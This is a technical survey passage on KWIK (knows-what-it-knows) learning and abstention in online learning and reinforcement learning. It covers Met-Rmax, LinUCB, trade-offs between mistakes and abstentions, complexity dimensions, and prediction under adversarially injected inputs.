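Many tasks are *factored* Markov decision processes, whose states are made up of several components that each depend on only a few others. *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) uses a benchmark of this kind, in which an administrator looks after eight computers connected in a ring and at each step reboots one or does nothing. A working computer with two working neighbours fails with probability 0.05, and each failed neighbour raises that probability by 0.3. Each running computer adds 1 to the reward at every step, and each reboot subtracts 1.

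The eight machines have 2⁸ = 256 joint states. With nine actions and 256 possible next states, a plain table would hold 589,824 probabilities. The KWIK learners described earlier can be stacked to avoid this:

1. A coin learner estimates one probability, such as the chance that machine 3 will be running at the next step if machines 2, 3 and 4 are running now and the administrator does nothing.
2. An input-partition learner keeps one coin for each combination of those three machines' states and each action, which makes 8 × 9 = 72 coins for machine 3.
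3. A cross-product learner puts the eight machines together and predicts the whole next state, with 576 coins in all.
4. A noisy union learner finds out which machines affect which, if the agent doesn't know the wiring.

Li and colleagues use the noisy union as the top-level algorithm, to compare complete wiring diagrams. If each machine depends on three of the eight, there are 56 possible sets of influences for one machine and 56⁸, or about 97 trillion, possible diagrams for the whole network. Diuk and colleagues instead run a separate union for each machine and action, so each union compares only 56 candidates.

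In the *k-meteorologists problem*, a newcomer to a town hears k forecasters give the chance of rain every morning and wants to know whom to trust. A single day can mislead. If the true chance of rain is 80%, a forecaster who says 50% has a smaller squared error on every dry day than one who says 80%. Over many days, though, the correct forecaster has an average squared error of 0.16, against 0.25 for the other. In the *adaptive* version, the forecasters are KWIK learners that are still learning.

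The algorithm extends the noisy union from two learners to k. When the highest and lowest forecasts are more than ε apart, it abstains and updates a running comparison for every pair of learners whose forecasts differ by at least ε/2. After m updates for a pair, it discards the learner with the larger total error.

The number of abstentions grows only roughly in proportion to k, even though there are about k²/2 pairs of forecasters. Whenever a disagreement causes an abstention, the correct forecaster must differ by at least ε/2 from either the highest or the lowest, so the abstention updates at least one of the k − 1 comparisons that involve the correct forecaster. Each of these comparisons can be updated at most m times. With m of order ln(k/δ)/ε², disagreements cause at most on the order of (k/ε²) ln(k/δ) abstentions, in addition to those the forecasters make while learning. Diuk and colleagues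 also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do much better. The best earlier method needed k² in place of k.

For a network of n components with A actions, where each component depends on at most D others, the resulting agent, Met-Rmax, has a sample complexity of order n^(D+3)·A·D/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. The high powers of ε and 1 − γ come from two steps of the general argument. A coin learner with accuracy proportional to ε(1 − γ)² requires a number of tosses proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), and the limit on poor steps multiplies this by a factor proportional to 1/(ε(1 − γ)²).

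### Experiments with KWIK learners

Diuk and colleagues compared Met-Rmax with the earlier method, SLF-Rmax, and with Factored-Rmax, which is given the structure in advance. On the ring of computers, Factored-Rmax learned fastest, and Met-Rmax found the structure much sooner than SLF-Rmax. In a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each, averaged over ten runs, Met-Rmax matched Factored-Rmax within the margin of error, even though it had to discover the structure.

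The stock-market comparison somewhat favours Met-Rmax, because SLF-Rmax kept its published settings while Diuk and colleagues searched for the smallest threshold at which Met-Rmax still reached an optimal policy, which was seven observations. By Hoeffding's inequality, seven tosses are enough to estimate a coin's bias only to within 0.51 at 95% confidence, which is almost no information. The agent therefore used the structure of a KWIK learner, but its good results don't come from the KWIK guarantee.

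Diuk and colleagues also used the meteorologists method to choose a sensor for a LEGO robot. The floor had two artificial terrains, and on one of them the commands for left and right were swapped, as were those for forward and backward. Each of four sensors divided the floor differently, and only one division matched the terrains. A robot that had to find the right sensor learned the same policy as one that was given it from the start. A robot that combined all four sensors also learned that policy, but its total reward fell below −28 before it did, because it had to learn about many more kinds of floor. A robot with a wrong sensor never learned to reach the goal.

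KWIK learners can also handle rewards that arrive only as a sum. An investor who sees only the day's total profit has to work out what each holding contributed, which is a linear regression problem. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) replaced Strehl and Littman's two tests for when to abstain while learning a linear rule with one. Its learner keeps the matrix Q = (I + DᵀD)⁻¹, where the rows of D are the inputs on which it abstained. It abstains on a new input x if the length of Qx reaches a threshold α. If x has length 1 and lies in a direction the learner has never seen, Qx also has length 1. If the learner has observed only that input, m times, the length is 1/(1 + m).

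The proof that the learner seldom abstains uses the trace of Q (the sum of its diagonal entries), which starts at n, the number of input components, and stays positive. Each abstention lowers the trace by at least α²/2, so the learner abstains at most 2n/α² times. Ignoring logarithms again, this gives a KWIK bound of order n/ε⁴ when the noise term dominates, compared with Strehl and Littman's n³/ε⁴. For ten components and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 100,000 and ten million.

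Walsh and colleagues tested six ways of learning rewards in the same stock market, with 20 runs of 250 steps each. The two agents based on the new regression method learned fastest. An agent with Strehl and Littman's learner took longer, and one that kept a separate entry for every state took far longer. Ordinary regression with occasional random actions never found the correct model. Ordinary regression with no deliberate exploration found it, though more slowly, so in this market the ability to abstain saved time but wasn't essential. One of the two fastest agents never output ⊥. It started with reward estimates that were too high and lowered them as it gathered data, which encourages exploration without a sharp line between known and unknown.

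### A robot on rocks and a news page

Brunskill and colleagues had a LEGO robot drive across carpet and rocks to a goal near the edge of its arena. Their algorithm, CORL, assumes that each action shifts the robot by the same average amount, plus Gaussian noise, everywhere on one type of terrain. CORL treated each pairing of terrain and action as known after four trials, a number the researchers chose by informal experiment, so two terrains and three actions required 24 trials. For comparison, plain Rmax on a 40 × 30 × 10 grid of positions and orientations would have needed 144,000 trials at the same threshold. Over three runs, the robot learned to collect near-optimal reward consistently.

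They also simulated a drive to work with speeds recorded from 27 cars around Boston. The recorded speeds were not Gaussian, so the true rule was outside the hypothesis class. CORL still reached the workplace consistently. Between episodes 10 and 50, it averaged a reward of 0.27 with separate models for three road types and 0.00 with a single model. Q-learning, a standard method that builds no model of the world, averaged −3.25.

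CORL is less closely tied to KWIK than Met-Rmax is. Like Rmax, it decides what is known by counting, but it counts per terrain instead of per state. Brunskill and colleagues prove their result in the PAC style and mention KWIK as a further justification.

The largest test in this line of work is also the furthest from KWIK. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, chose articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page. Here the agent's choice doesn't affect which visitor comes next, so there is no long-term plan, but it still learns only about the articles it shows. Their algorithm, LinUCB, describes a visitor and an article by a vector x and shows the article with the highest score

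x·θ̂ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated chance of a click. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. In it, A is the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over the article's past showings, much like the matrix that Walsh and colleagues invert to get Q. For 95% confidence, α is about 2.36. If x has length 1, a new article gets a bonus of 2.36, which falls to 0.24 after 99 showings to identical visitors.

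LinUCB never outputs ⊥. It treats uncertainty as a matter of degree, whereas Rmax classes things as known or unknown, so LinUCB may choose a better-known article with a high click rate over an uncertain one. Li, Chu and colleagues tested it on more than 33 million recorded events, and it drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored who the visitor was. The events came from a "random bucket" of visits, described in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), in which Yahoo picked the articles at random. A log of an editor's favourites would have contained little evidence about the articles the editor passed over. The result is good evidence for exploring where estimates are uncertain, but the experiment didn't test a learner that must be right whenever it answers.

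### When optimism is the wrong default

In all these experiments, a bad choice did little harm. A visitor ignored an article, or a simulated investor lost money. When Brunskill and colleagues' robot left its arena, it received a reward of −1 and went back to the start.

Suppose instead the unopened door leads to a stairwell, where a fall would destroy the robot. Rmax assumes the door is worth 10, so a robot three steps away goes through it. The guarantee allows this because it compares the agent's policy with the best one *from its current state*. Once the robot is destroyed, every policy is worth zero, so whatever it does next counts as optimal. The fatal choice adds only a handful of poor steps to the total, so the agent can meet its bound while losing all the reward it could have earned.

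The optimism comes from Rmax, not from the KWIK learner, whose ⊥ means only that it can't yet predict the outcome. An agent could use the same learner and assume the worst about unknown pairs. It would then never open the door, but it would also stay in its corridor forever if the door led to a room that gave twice the reward. The agent could also ask a mentor who already knows which doors are safe whenever the learner outputs ⊥.

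## The cost of never being wrong, and the gain from allowing a few mistakes

The main objection to the KWIK model is that it makes some very easy problems almost impossible. The standard example is a lock that opens to only one of 2ⁿ codes. A learner that may make one mistake never needs to abstain, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times. The possible rules for the lock are called *singletons*, because each one labels a single input "yes".

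For n = 20, the KWIK learner may abstain 1,048,575 times to avoid one mistake. Allowing it to fail with probability δ hardly reduces this number. If the adversary picks the right code at random, a learner that answers "no" to 5% of the codes without checking them risks failure in 5% of runs, so with δ = 0.05 it may still have to abstain on the other 95%.

*Conjunctions*, rules that require several conditions at once, have the same problem. Suppose a machine has n switches and starts only if certain switches are in certain positions, while the others don't matter. A learner that is allowed mistakes predicts "won't start" until the machine starts. It then lists the positions of all n switches and predicts a start only when every position on the list matches. Its predictions of a start are always right, because the list includes every position that matters. Each later mistake is therefore an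 unexpected start, which lets the learner remove at least one position from the list, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. But if every switch matters, only one combination starts the machine, as with the lock, and a KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times.

Li and colleagues give a lower bound of order 2^(n/2) for conjunctions. A bound of this size holds even if rules can require switches to be on but never off. If the switches are arranged in pairs and the machine starts exactly when one particular switch in each pair is on, there are 2^(n/2) possible rules. When the adversary shows only settings with exactly one switch on in each pair, each setting starts the machine under exactly one rule, so these rules behave like singletons. With 40 switches, the learner that may err makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may abstain more than a million times.

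### Trading a mistake for many abstentions

Sayedi and colleagues let the learner make up to k mistakes and ask how few abstentions it then needs. They also change the protocol so that the learner sees the true label in every round, including after a wrong answer.

Enumeration abstains if even one remaining rule disagrees with the others. An algorithm that is allowed a few mistakes can answer with the majority unless the minority is large. Suppose there are a million rules and the algorithm may make one mistake. It sets a threshold of 1,000, the square root of a million. It answers with the majority if fewer than 1,000 of the remaining rules are in the minority, and otherwise it abstains.

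Each abstention then eliminates at least 1,000 rules, whichever label turns out to be true, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first mistake. When it makes a mistake, the majority was wrong, so only the minority survives, and it contains fewer than 1,000 rules. The learner then switches to enumeration and abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is below 2,000 abstentions, compared with 999,999 for a learner that is not allowed any mistakes.

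A puzzle about eggs shows how to reduce this further. Someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall, in as few drops as possible. An egg that survives rules out only the floors up to that height, while one that breaks leaves only the floors below in question but uses up an egg. Similarly, an abstention may eliminate only a few rules, while a mistake leaves only a few. A learner allowed k mistakes corresponds to a person with k + 1 eggs, because a learner with no mistakes left is like a person with one egg, who has to go up one floor at a time, as enumeration does with rules.

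With two eggs and a million floors, the best plan is to start at floor 1,414, then go up 1,413 floors, then 1,412, and so on. Each extra drop of the first egg leaves one fewer floor to test with the second, so the total never exceeds 1,414 drops. The learner can copy this plan by lowering its threshold after every abstention, which reduces the bound from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), or 1,414 for a million rules.

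If the learner may make two mistakes, it starts with a threshold of 10,000. It abstains at most 100 times before the first mistake, which leaves at most 10,000 rules. It then lowers the threshold to 100, abstains at most 100 more times before the second mistake, and is left with at most 100 rules to enumerate. The total is about 300. In general, the starting threshold is |H|^(k/(k+1)), and the learner goes through k + 1 stages with at most |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions each, so it abstains at most

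(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1))

times.

### Avoiding the count of votes

This algorithm must count the votes of all the remaining rules, which is impractical for large classes. Sayedi and colleagues found faster methods for two kinds of rule. One is *monotone disjunctions*, which answer "yes" if any of certain features is present. For example, a meal makes someone ill if it contains an ingredient they are allergic to. With 100 ingredients, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of allergies. A learner that must always answer can limit its mistakes to n, the number of ingredients.

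The faster learner sorts ingredients into known harmful, known safe and unknown. It is certain about any meal that contains a known harmful ingredient or only known safe ones. If a meal has no known harmful ingredient and exactly one unknown one, the learner abstains, and the outcome shows whether that ingredient is harmful. If there are two or more unknown ingredients, it predicts illness. When that prediction is wrong, all the unknown ingredients in the meal must be safe, so each mistake identifies at least two of the n ingredients as safe. The learner therefore makes at most n/2 mistakes, and if it makes M mistakes, it abstains at most n − 2M times. The mistakes and abstentions together never exceed n, so if an abstention is less harmful than a mistake, this method has a better worst case than always answering.

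A more elaborate version makes at most n/3 mistakes but may abstain up to 3n/2 − 3M times. It also abstains on meals with exactly two unknown ingredients, and if such a meal causes illness, it records that at least one of the pair is harmful. Suppose it later predicts illness for a meal that contains one of the pair and another unsettled ingredient, and the prediction is wrong. Both those ingredients must be safe, so the other member of the pair must be harmful, and one mistake has settled three ingredients.

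In *Learning Disjunctions*, Demaine and Zadimoghaddam (2013) reduced the mistakes to any chosen fraction ε of n. For a fixed ε, the number of abstentions grows only in proportion to n, but the constant grows doubly exponentially in 1/ε. They also found an algorithm that makes on the order of n·log log n/log n mistakes and about n²·log log n abstentions, and takes roughly n³ time per answer. They proved that the mistakes can't be reduced much further without far more abstentions, because any learner whose mistakes grow more slowly than n/log n must have abstentions that grow faster than any polynomial in n.

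The other kind of rule separates two classes with a flat boundary. The version space is infinite, but each rule is a vector of weights, and the vectors that fit the data fill a convex region. Sayedi and colleagues draw random vectors from this region and poll those instead of counting every rule's vote. They assume that no input of length 1 comes closer than a margin γ to the true boundary. Without this margin, an adversary could keep halving the undecided region, as with threshold rules.

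In d dimensions, a learner allowed k mistakes abstains on the order of R^(1/k)·log R times, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d. For d = 10 and γ = 0.1, R^(1/k) is about 1,064 with five mistakes and 33 with ten. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* points out that k need only grow in proportion to d to keep the number of abstentions polynomial in 1/γ.

### Measuring how hard a class is

The bound of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the number of rules. But a learner allowed one mistake never has to abstain on singletons, while it still needs about 1,414 abstentions for a million threshold rules. A better measure has to account for how the rules disagree.

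For learners that never abstain, the Littlestone dimension is such a measure. Suppose a number counts as "low" if it is at most some cut-off, and the cut-off is 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adversary asks about 3 and declares the learner's answer wrong. If the true label is "low", the cut-off is 3 or 4, and the adversary asks about 4. If it is "high", the cut-off is 1 or 2, and the adversary asks about 2. Either way, it can declare the learner wrong again. The adversary's plan is a tree with an input at each branching point and a branch for each label. Every path must fit some rule in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which all paths are equally long, here 2.

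Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, add abstention to this game. Each branching point of the tree now also fixes the label the adversary reveals if the learner abstains. For a limit of k mistakes, the *extended Littlestone dimension* is the largest number m for which some tree forces at least m mistakes and abstentions in total. They prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee a total below this dimension, and they give an algorithm that matches it. When the remaining rules disagree, the algorithm calculates how large the dimension could be after a wrong "yes", a wrong "no" or an abstention, and chooses the output with the smallest result.

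With the four cut-offs and no mistakes allowed, the adversary asks about 2, 3 and 4 in turn and answers "low" to the first two. The learner has to abstain all three times, so the extended dimension is 3. If the learner may make one mistake, the dimension falls to 2.

For any finite class, Zhang and Chaudhuri show that the dimension is at most the largest t for which

1 + t + C(t, 2) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

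where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. Threshold rules reach this limit exactly. For a million rules, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Limit on mistakes | Most abstentions (Sayedi and colleagues' general formula) | Most mistakes and abstentions together (Zhang and Chaudhuri) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
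| 9 | 39 | 20 |

Halving, which always answers, can make up to 19 mistakes on a class of this size. A learner allowed nine mistakes needs at most 20 mistakes and abstentions combined, so the maximum number of mistakes falls by more than half while the worst-case total rises by only one. Most of the abstentions in KWIK are needed only to rule out the last mistake or two.

This isn't true of every class. Suppose a lock has infinitely many possible codes, and up to l of them open it. A learner that is allowed l mistakes can answer "no" to every new code and never abstain. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if the learner is allowed only l − 1 mistakes, an adversary can make it abstain without end.

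When no mistakes are allowed, the extended dimension is exactly the KWIK bound for noise-free yes/no labels: the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. For this case, the result answers Li and colleagues' 2008 question about what makes a class KWIK-learnable. It also shows that enumeration is optimal for every finite class, although the |H| − 1 bound for enumeration is often too high. The theory does not cover numerical outputs or noisy labels.

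The *eluder dimension* covers more of those cases. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced it in 2013 to analyse optimistic exploration like that of Rmax and LinUCB. An input depends on earlier inputs if any two rules that nearly agree on the earlier ones must also nearly agree on the new one. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence in which no input depends on those before it. For linear rules, it is the number of components multiplied by a logarithmic factor.

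Whenever enumeration abstains, two remaining rules agree on all the inputs labelled so far and disagree on the new one. The inputs on which it abstains therefore form a sequence of this kind, so without noise the eluder dimension is an upper limit on the KWIK bound. With noise, a learner can keep every rule that fits the data well enough and abstain when two of them differ by more than ε on a new input. Russo and Van Roy's argument limits the number of these abstentions to roughly the eluder dimension multiplied by 1/ε² and by a term for the noise and the size of the class. A small eluder dimension is therefore enough for KWIK learning, but it doesn't give the exact number of abstentions.

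Few classes are known to be KWIK-learnable. *reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that this is hard to show for anything more complicated than linear predictors or a small finite set of experts.

### When every rule in the class is wrong

If the true rule is outside the class, the rules may vote unanimously only because they all make the same error. The extreme case is a class with one rule, whose vote is always unanimous. Zhang and Chaudhuri use such a class to show how much a learner loses when its best rule has even a few exceptions.

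Suppose a filter's only rule is "every payment is legitimate", but up to l payments are fraudulent. Whenever the filter abstains on a new payment, the adversary labels the payment "legitimate". When the filter answers, the adversary gives the payment the opposite label, which uses up at most one of the l exceptions, so the filter's first l answers are all wrong. If the filter is allowed fewer than l mistakes, it has to abstain on every new payment once it reaches its limit, and a filter allowed no mistakes has to do so from the start even if only one payment could be fraudulent.

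A finite class H is learnable again if the limit on mistakes, k, is at least the number of exceptions, l. Zhang and Chaudhuri bound the total number of mistakes and abstentions by e(k + 1)·|H|^(1/(k+1−l)), where e ≈ 2.718. For a million rules and three exceptions, the bound is about 10.9 million with a limit of three mistakes, 13,600 with four and 1,630 with five. The learner has to know l in advance. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension d, a limit of l mistakes is too strict, and the learner must be allowed l + d.

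Numerical predictions allow a different compromise, because a rule can be slightly wrong everywhere instead of completely wrong on a few inputs. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the best rule in the class to have a nonzero error. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach as giving the learner a number Δ such that some rule in the class is within Δ of the truth. The learner abstains a limited number of times, and its answers may be wrong by slightly more than 2Δ.

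A small change to enumeration shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a finite class contains a rule whose predictions are always within Δ = 1 of the true cost of a road, and the labels are noise-free. The learner discards a rule only when it misses an observed cost by more than 1, so it never discards the good rule. If the remaining predictions for a new road range from 10 to 12, the learner answers with the midpoint, 11. The good rule's prediction is within 1 of that answer and within 1 of the true cost, so the error is at most 2. If the predictions span more than 2, the learner abstains and then sees the true cost. That cost can't be within 1 of both the highest and lowest predictions, so the learner discards at least one rule, and the limit of |H| − 1 abstentions still holds.

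Szita and Szepesvári show that an efficient learner of this weaker kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. However, its answers are less accurate, and learning can be substantially slower than in the standard model, even for simple problems. The compromise also doesn't help with yes/no labels, because a rule's answer can't be only slightly wrong.

### When the learner sees the label

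The benefit of allowing mistakes depends on the learner finding out about them. In the original KWIK protocol, the learner sees a label only after it abstains. If it answers "no" to the code that opens the lock, it never discovers the error, so an adversary can show it the same code in every round and cause unlimited mistakes. When no mistakes are permitted, it doesn't matter whether labels also follow predictions, because the learner would gain no information from the label after a correct answer.

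Labels that appear only after an abstention are common in practice. Gangrade and colleagues give the example of a smart speaker that can handle a request with its own small model or send it to a large, accurate model on a server. The speaker gets the accurate answer only if it sends the request. Gangrade and colleagues don't assume that the small model can learn to handle every request, so some may always have to go to the server. They therefore let the rules in their class abstain too, and compare the learner with the rule that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes over the whole run.

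The learner discards any rule that it has seen make a mistake. If the remaining rules all give the same output, it uses that output, which may be ⊥. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p to check them, and otherwise gives one of the rules' answers. Suppose there are ten rules, a million requests and p = 0.01. The random checks add at most about 10,000 abstentions. A faulty rule makes about 99 unobserved mistakes, on average, before a check exposes it, so the expected total is fewer than 1,000 mistakes.

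A higher p exposes faulty rules sooner but causes more unnecessary abstentions. Over T rounds, ignoring logarithms and the size of the class, the learner can limit mistakes to the order of T^μ and excess abstentions to the order of T^(1−μ), for any μ between 0 and 1. With μ = 1/2, both grow like √T. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can achieve exponents that add up to less than 1.

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies the case in which the learner receives the correct label only if it answers. One example is a voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase, which doesn't reveal whether its best guess was right. Each mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss, and each abstention adds a fixed amount c between 0 and 1. In each round, the learner follows one of K experts, each with its own rule for when to abstain. Answering reveals every expert's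 loss for that round, while abstaining reveals only the losses of experts that would also have abstained.

Here a learner has to risk answering to get information, whereas a KWIK learner gets it by abstaining. For adversarial inputs, Cortes and colleagues' algorithm has an expected total loss at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K) above that of the best of K experts over T rounds, where a mistake counts as 1 and an abstention as c. For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and c = 0.2, which makes one mistake count the same as five abstentions, the bound is about 219. The guarantee covers only the total loss, so it sets no separate limit on mistakes.

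Sometimes the learner's answer determines whether it sees the correct label. Someone who is warned that a meal will make them ill skips it and never finds out whether it was safe. Li and colleagues call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*. The disjunction learner described earlier would be unable to learn from its mistakes under this feedback, because they are all false alarms. If a safe meal had two unknown ingredients, the learner would warn against it every time and never get the label that would correct it.

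## Abstention when some inputs are hostile or mistakes are irreversible

In the KWIK model, the adversary chooses every input, so it can force a learner to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times on a lock with 2ⁿ codes. Few real systems face an adversary this strong. A clinic's diagnostic program, for example, mostly handles ordinary patients, with an occasional case unlike anything in its records. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model for this mix of inputs, in which abstentions count against the learner only on ordinary inputs.

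### Ordinary inputs mixed with hostile ones

Before the run, the adversary picks a true rule from the class and a fixed distribution for the ordinary inputs. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

1. The adversary decides whether to insert an input of its own choice. If it doesn't, the input comes at random from the fixed distribution.
2. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and outputs a label or ⊥.
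3. The learner sees the true label.

Mistakes count on every input, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs, where they are called *wrongful abstentions*. Abstaining on inputs the adversary inserted does not add to the wrongful abstentions, even if the adversary inserts one in every round.

This changes the outcome for threshold rules, where an adversary who keeps halving the interval can make a KWIK learner abstain forever. The learner can keep answering only when all the remaining rules agree, because abstentions on the inserted midpoints no longer count against it. It abstains on an ordinary input only if that input falls between the largest "low" and the smallest "high" so far. Among n ordinary inputs, only the nearest one on each side of the cut-off could cause an abstention if it came last. Each input is equally likely to come last, so the chance of abstaining on the nth is at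 most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 29 wrongful abstentions on average, with no mistakes.

For other classes, a learner that waits for the remaining rules to agree abstains too often. Suppose a machine part fails only within some narrow band of temperatures, and a thousand readings were all safe. The band could still lie in any gap between those readings, so the remaining rules disagree about every new temperature. Goel and colleagues suggest comparing the nearest reading on each side, predicting their label if they match and abstaining otherwise. With a single band, this learner makes at most one mistake, because the mistake reveals where the band is. The number of wrongful abstentions grows only in proportion to log T.

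### Measuring doubt by shattering

A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labelling of them, and the VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers "high" and the larger "low". Temperature bands have a VC dimension of 2, because a band can contain both, just one or neither of two temperatures, but it can't contain the outer two of three and leave out the middle one.

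The rules for the lock have a VC dimension d of 1 however many codes there are, because no rule labels two codes "yes". A guarantee that depends on d rather than on the number of rules therefore avoids the exponential growth.

Goel and colleagues' learner uses the *shattering probability* ρₖ(V), the chance that the version space V shatters k fresh ordinary inputs. For k = 1, this is the chance that the remaining rules disagree about a fresh input. The learner starts with k = d. For each input, it splits V into the rules that answer "yes" and those that answer "no", and computes ρₖ for each part. If both values are at least 60% of ρₖ(V), it abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the label whose part has the larger value. If that prediction is wrong, only the other part remains, so ρₖ falls by at least 40%. Once ρₖ is below T⁻ᵏ, the learner reduces k by 1.

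Ordinary inputs seldom make this learner abstain. If both parts shatter the same k inputs, then V shatters those k inputs together with the new one. When each part keeps at least 60% of ρₖ(V), the two values sum to at least 1.2ρₖ(V), so V shatters the new input along with k fresh ones with probability at least 0.2ρₖ(V). Averaged over ordinary inputs, this probability is only ρₖ₊₁(V), so an ordinary input triggers an abstention with probability at most 5ρₖ₊₁(V)/ρₖ(V). At this stage ρₖ₊₁ is below T⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and ρₖ is above T⁻ᵏ, so the probability is at most 5/T, or about five wrongful abstentions per level over the whole run.

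The learner makes at most about d² ln T mistakes and at most 6d wrongful abstentions on average, however many inputs the adversary inserts. The same limits hold if the learner never sees a label after abstaining. Blanchard and colleagues lowered both limits in November 2026 by combining all the levels into one weighted sum of shattering probabilities, which avoids a separate allowance of mistakes for each level. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the limit on mistakes falls from about 1,380 to 480, and the limit on expected wrongful abstentions falls from 60 to 2.

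### When the distribution is unknown

Both learners calculate the shattering probabilities from the distribution of ordinary inputs, so they must know it in advance. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) call this a strong assumption because the obvious way to estimate the necessary quantities would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d. A clinic, for example, has records of past patients but does not know the exact probability of every combination of symptoms.

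The learner also can't simply estimate the probabilities from the stream. It could try leaving out each past input in turn and checking whether the other labels determine the missing one. Blanchard and colleagues show that an adversary can defeat this method by inserting many copies of an input whose label the learner already has. The copies determine each other's labels, so the share of doubtful inputs in the history falls towards zero even though the learner is still just as uncertain about fresh inputs.

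*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowledge of the distribution. Its algorithm, AbstainBoost, runs an enormous number of learners in parallel. Each learner treats a particular small set of rounds as ordinary and estimates shattering probabilities from those inputs alone. One of these assumptions is correct, but the algorithm cannot identify which one, so it discards learners that make too many mistakes, ignores some of each learner's early predictions, and takes majority votes among the learners that still give an answer.

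Up to logarithmic factors, AbstainBoost makes on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and d²T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions in T rounds, for any chosen α between 0 and 1/3. With α = 1/4 and d = 1, both are of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 in a million rounds.

Yu and Blanchard also prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable. For a certain class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to make, on average, at least T^α/32 mistakes or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions over T rounds. With α = 1/2, that means at least about 31 mistakes or 500 wrongful abstentions in a million rounds, and 31,250 mistakes or 500,000 wrongful abstentions in 10¹² rounds. Blanchard and colleagues' bound for a learner that knows the distribution grows much more slowly. It allows at most 48 mistakes in a million rounds, and at most 96 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions in 10¹² rounds.

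Edelman and Goel had already proved the case α = 1/2, and their argument shows how much the missing knowledge matters. It can be illustrated with a road network that branches at every stop, where a parcel follows one route outwards from the depot. The true rule labels the stops on that route "yes" and all others "no". The adversary divides a million rounds into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs are picked at random from 1,000 possible next stops, only one of which is on the route. One block, chosen at random, contains the ordinary inputs, and the adversary inserts the inputs in all the others.

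Because the learner cannot tell the blocks apart, abstaining has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongful, and answering "no" to a new stop has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, at least until the right stop has appeared. Either choice adds about a thousandth of an error per round, or on the order of 1,000 errors over a million rounds. A learner given the distribution could identify the ordinary block and abstain freely in all the others.

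A gap remained between T^(3α) and the lower bound of T^α. Blanchard and colleagues closed it with a learner that makes on the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. Balancing the two kinds of error gives a total of order √(dT), which is 1,000 for d = 1 and a million rounds.

Their learner also looks for sets of past inputs whose labels the rest of the history leaves open. But it doesn't calculate what proportion of the history they make up. It adds a fixed weight for each set, so an adversary can't dilute the total with copies. The learner answers only if a mistake would reduce the total by at least a quarter. Since the total can grow only slightly in each round, it can't absorb many such reductions, which limits the number of mistakes. (The final version gives older inputs more weight, which removes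 a logarithmic factor from the wrongful abstentions.)

These results are for an *oblivious* adversary, who fixes the inserted inputs before the run. An *adaptive* adversary can choose them in response to earlier inputs and the learner's answers. The proof for the oblivious case depends on reordering the ordinary inputs without changing the insertions around them. With an adaptive adversary, reordering the inputs would change the insertions, so the proof fails.

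When the distribution is unknown, it is still an open question whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against adaptive adversaries. The known results are for classes with additional structure, such as straight boundaries. In p dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues bound the number of mistakes for such boundaries by the order of T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T. Even for p = 2 and a million rounds, the second term is about 16 million, so the guarantee is useful only for far longer runs. Edelman and Goel's bound for lines in a plane is more informative. It is of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds, ignoring logarithms. Another obstacle is that calculating the weighted sums typically takes time exponential in d.

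All these guarantees also require the inserted inputs to be labelled correctly. This is plausible when the adversary chooses the inputs but can't change how people label them. A spammer can write any message, but a trained moderator still recognises it as spam. If the spammer can also file reports that the learner treats as labels, a single false report may eliminate the true rule from the version space, and the limit on mistakes then no longer applies.

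### Judging a whole test set at once

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues had earlier studied the batch version of this problem in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The learner receives n labelled training examples from an ordinary distribution. An adversary then takes n new inputs from the same distribution and replaces any number of them. The learner sees the whole unlabelled test set before deciding which inputs to answer.

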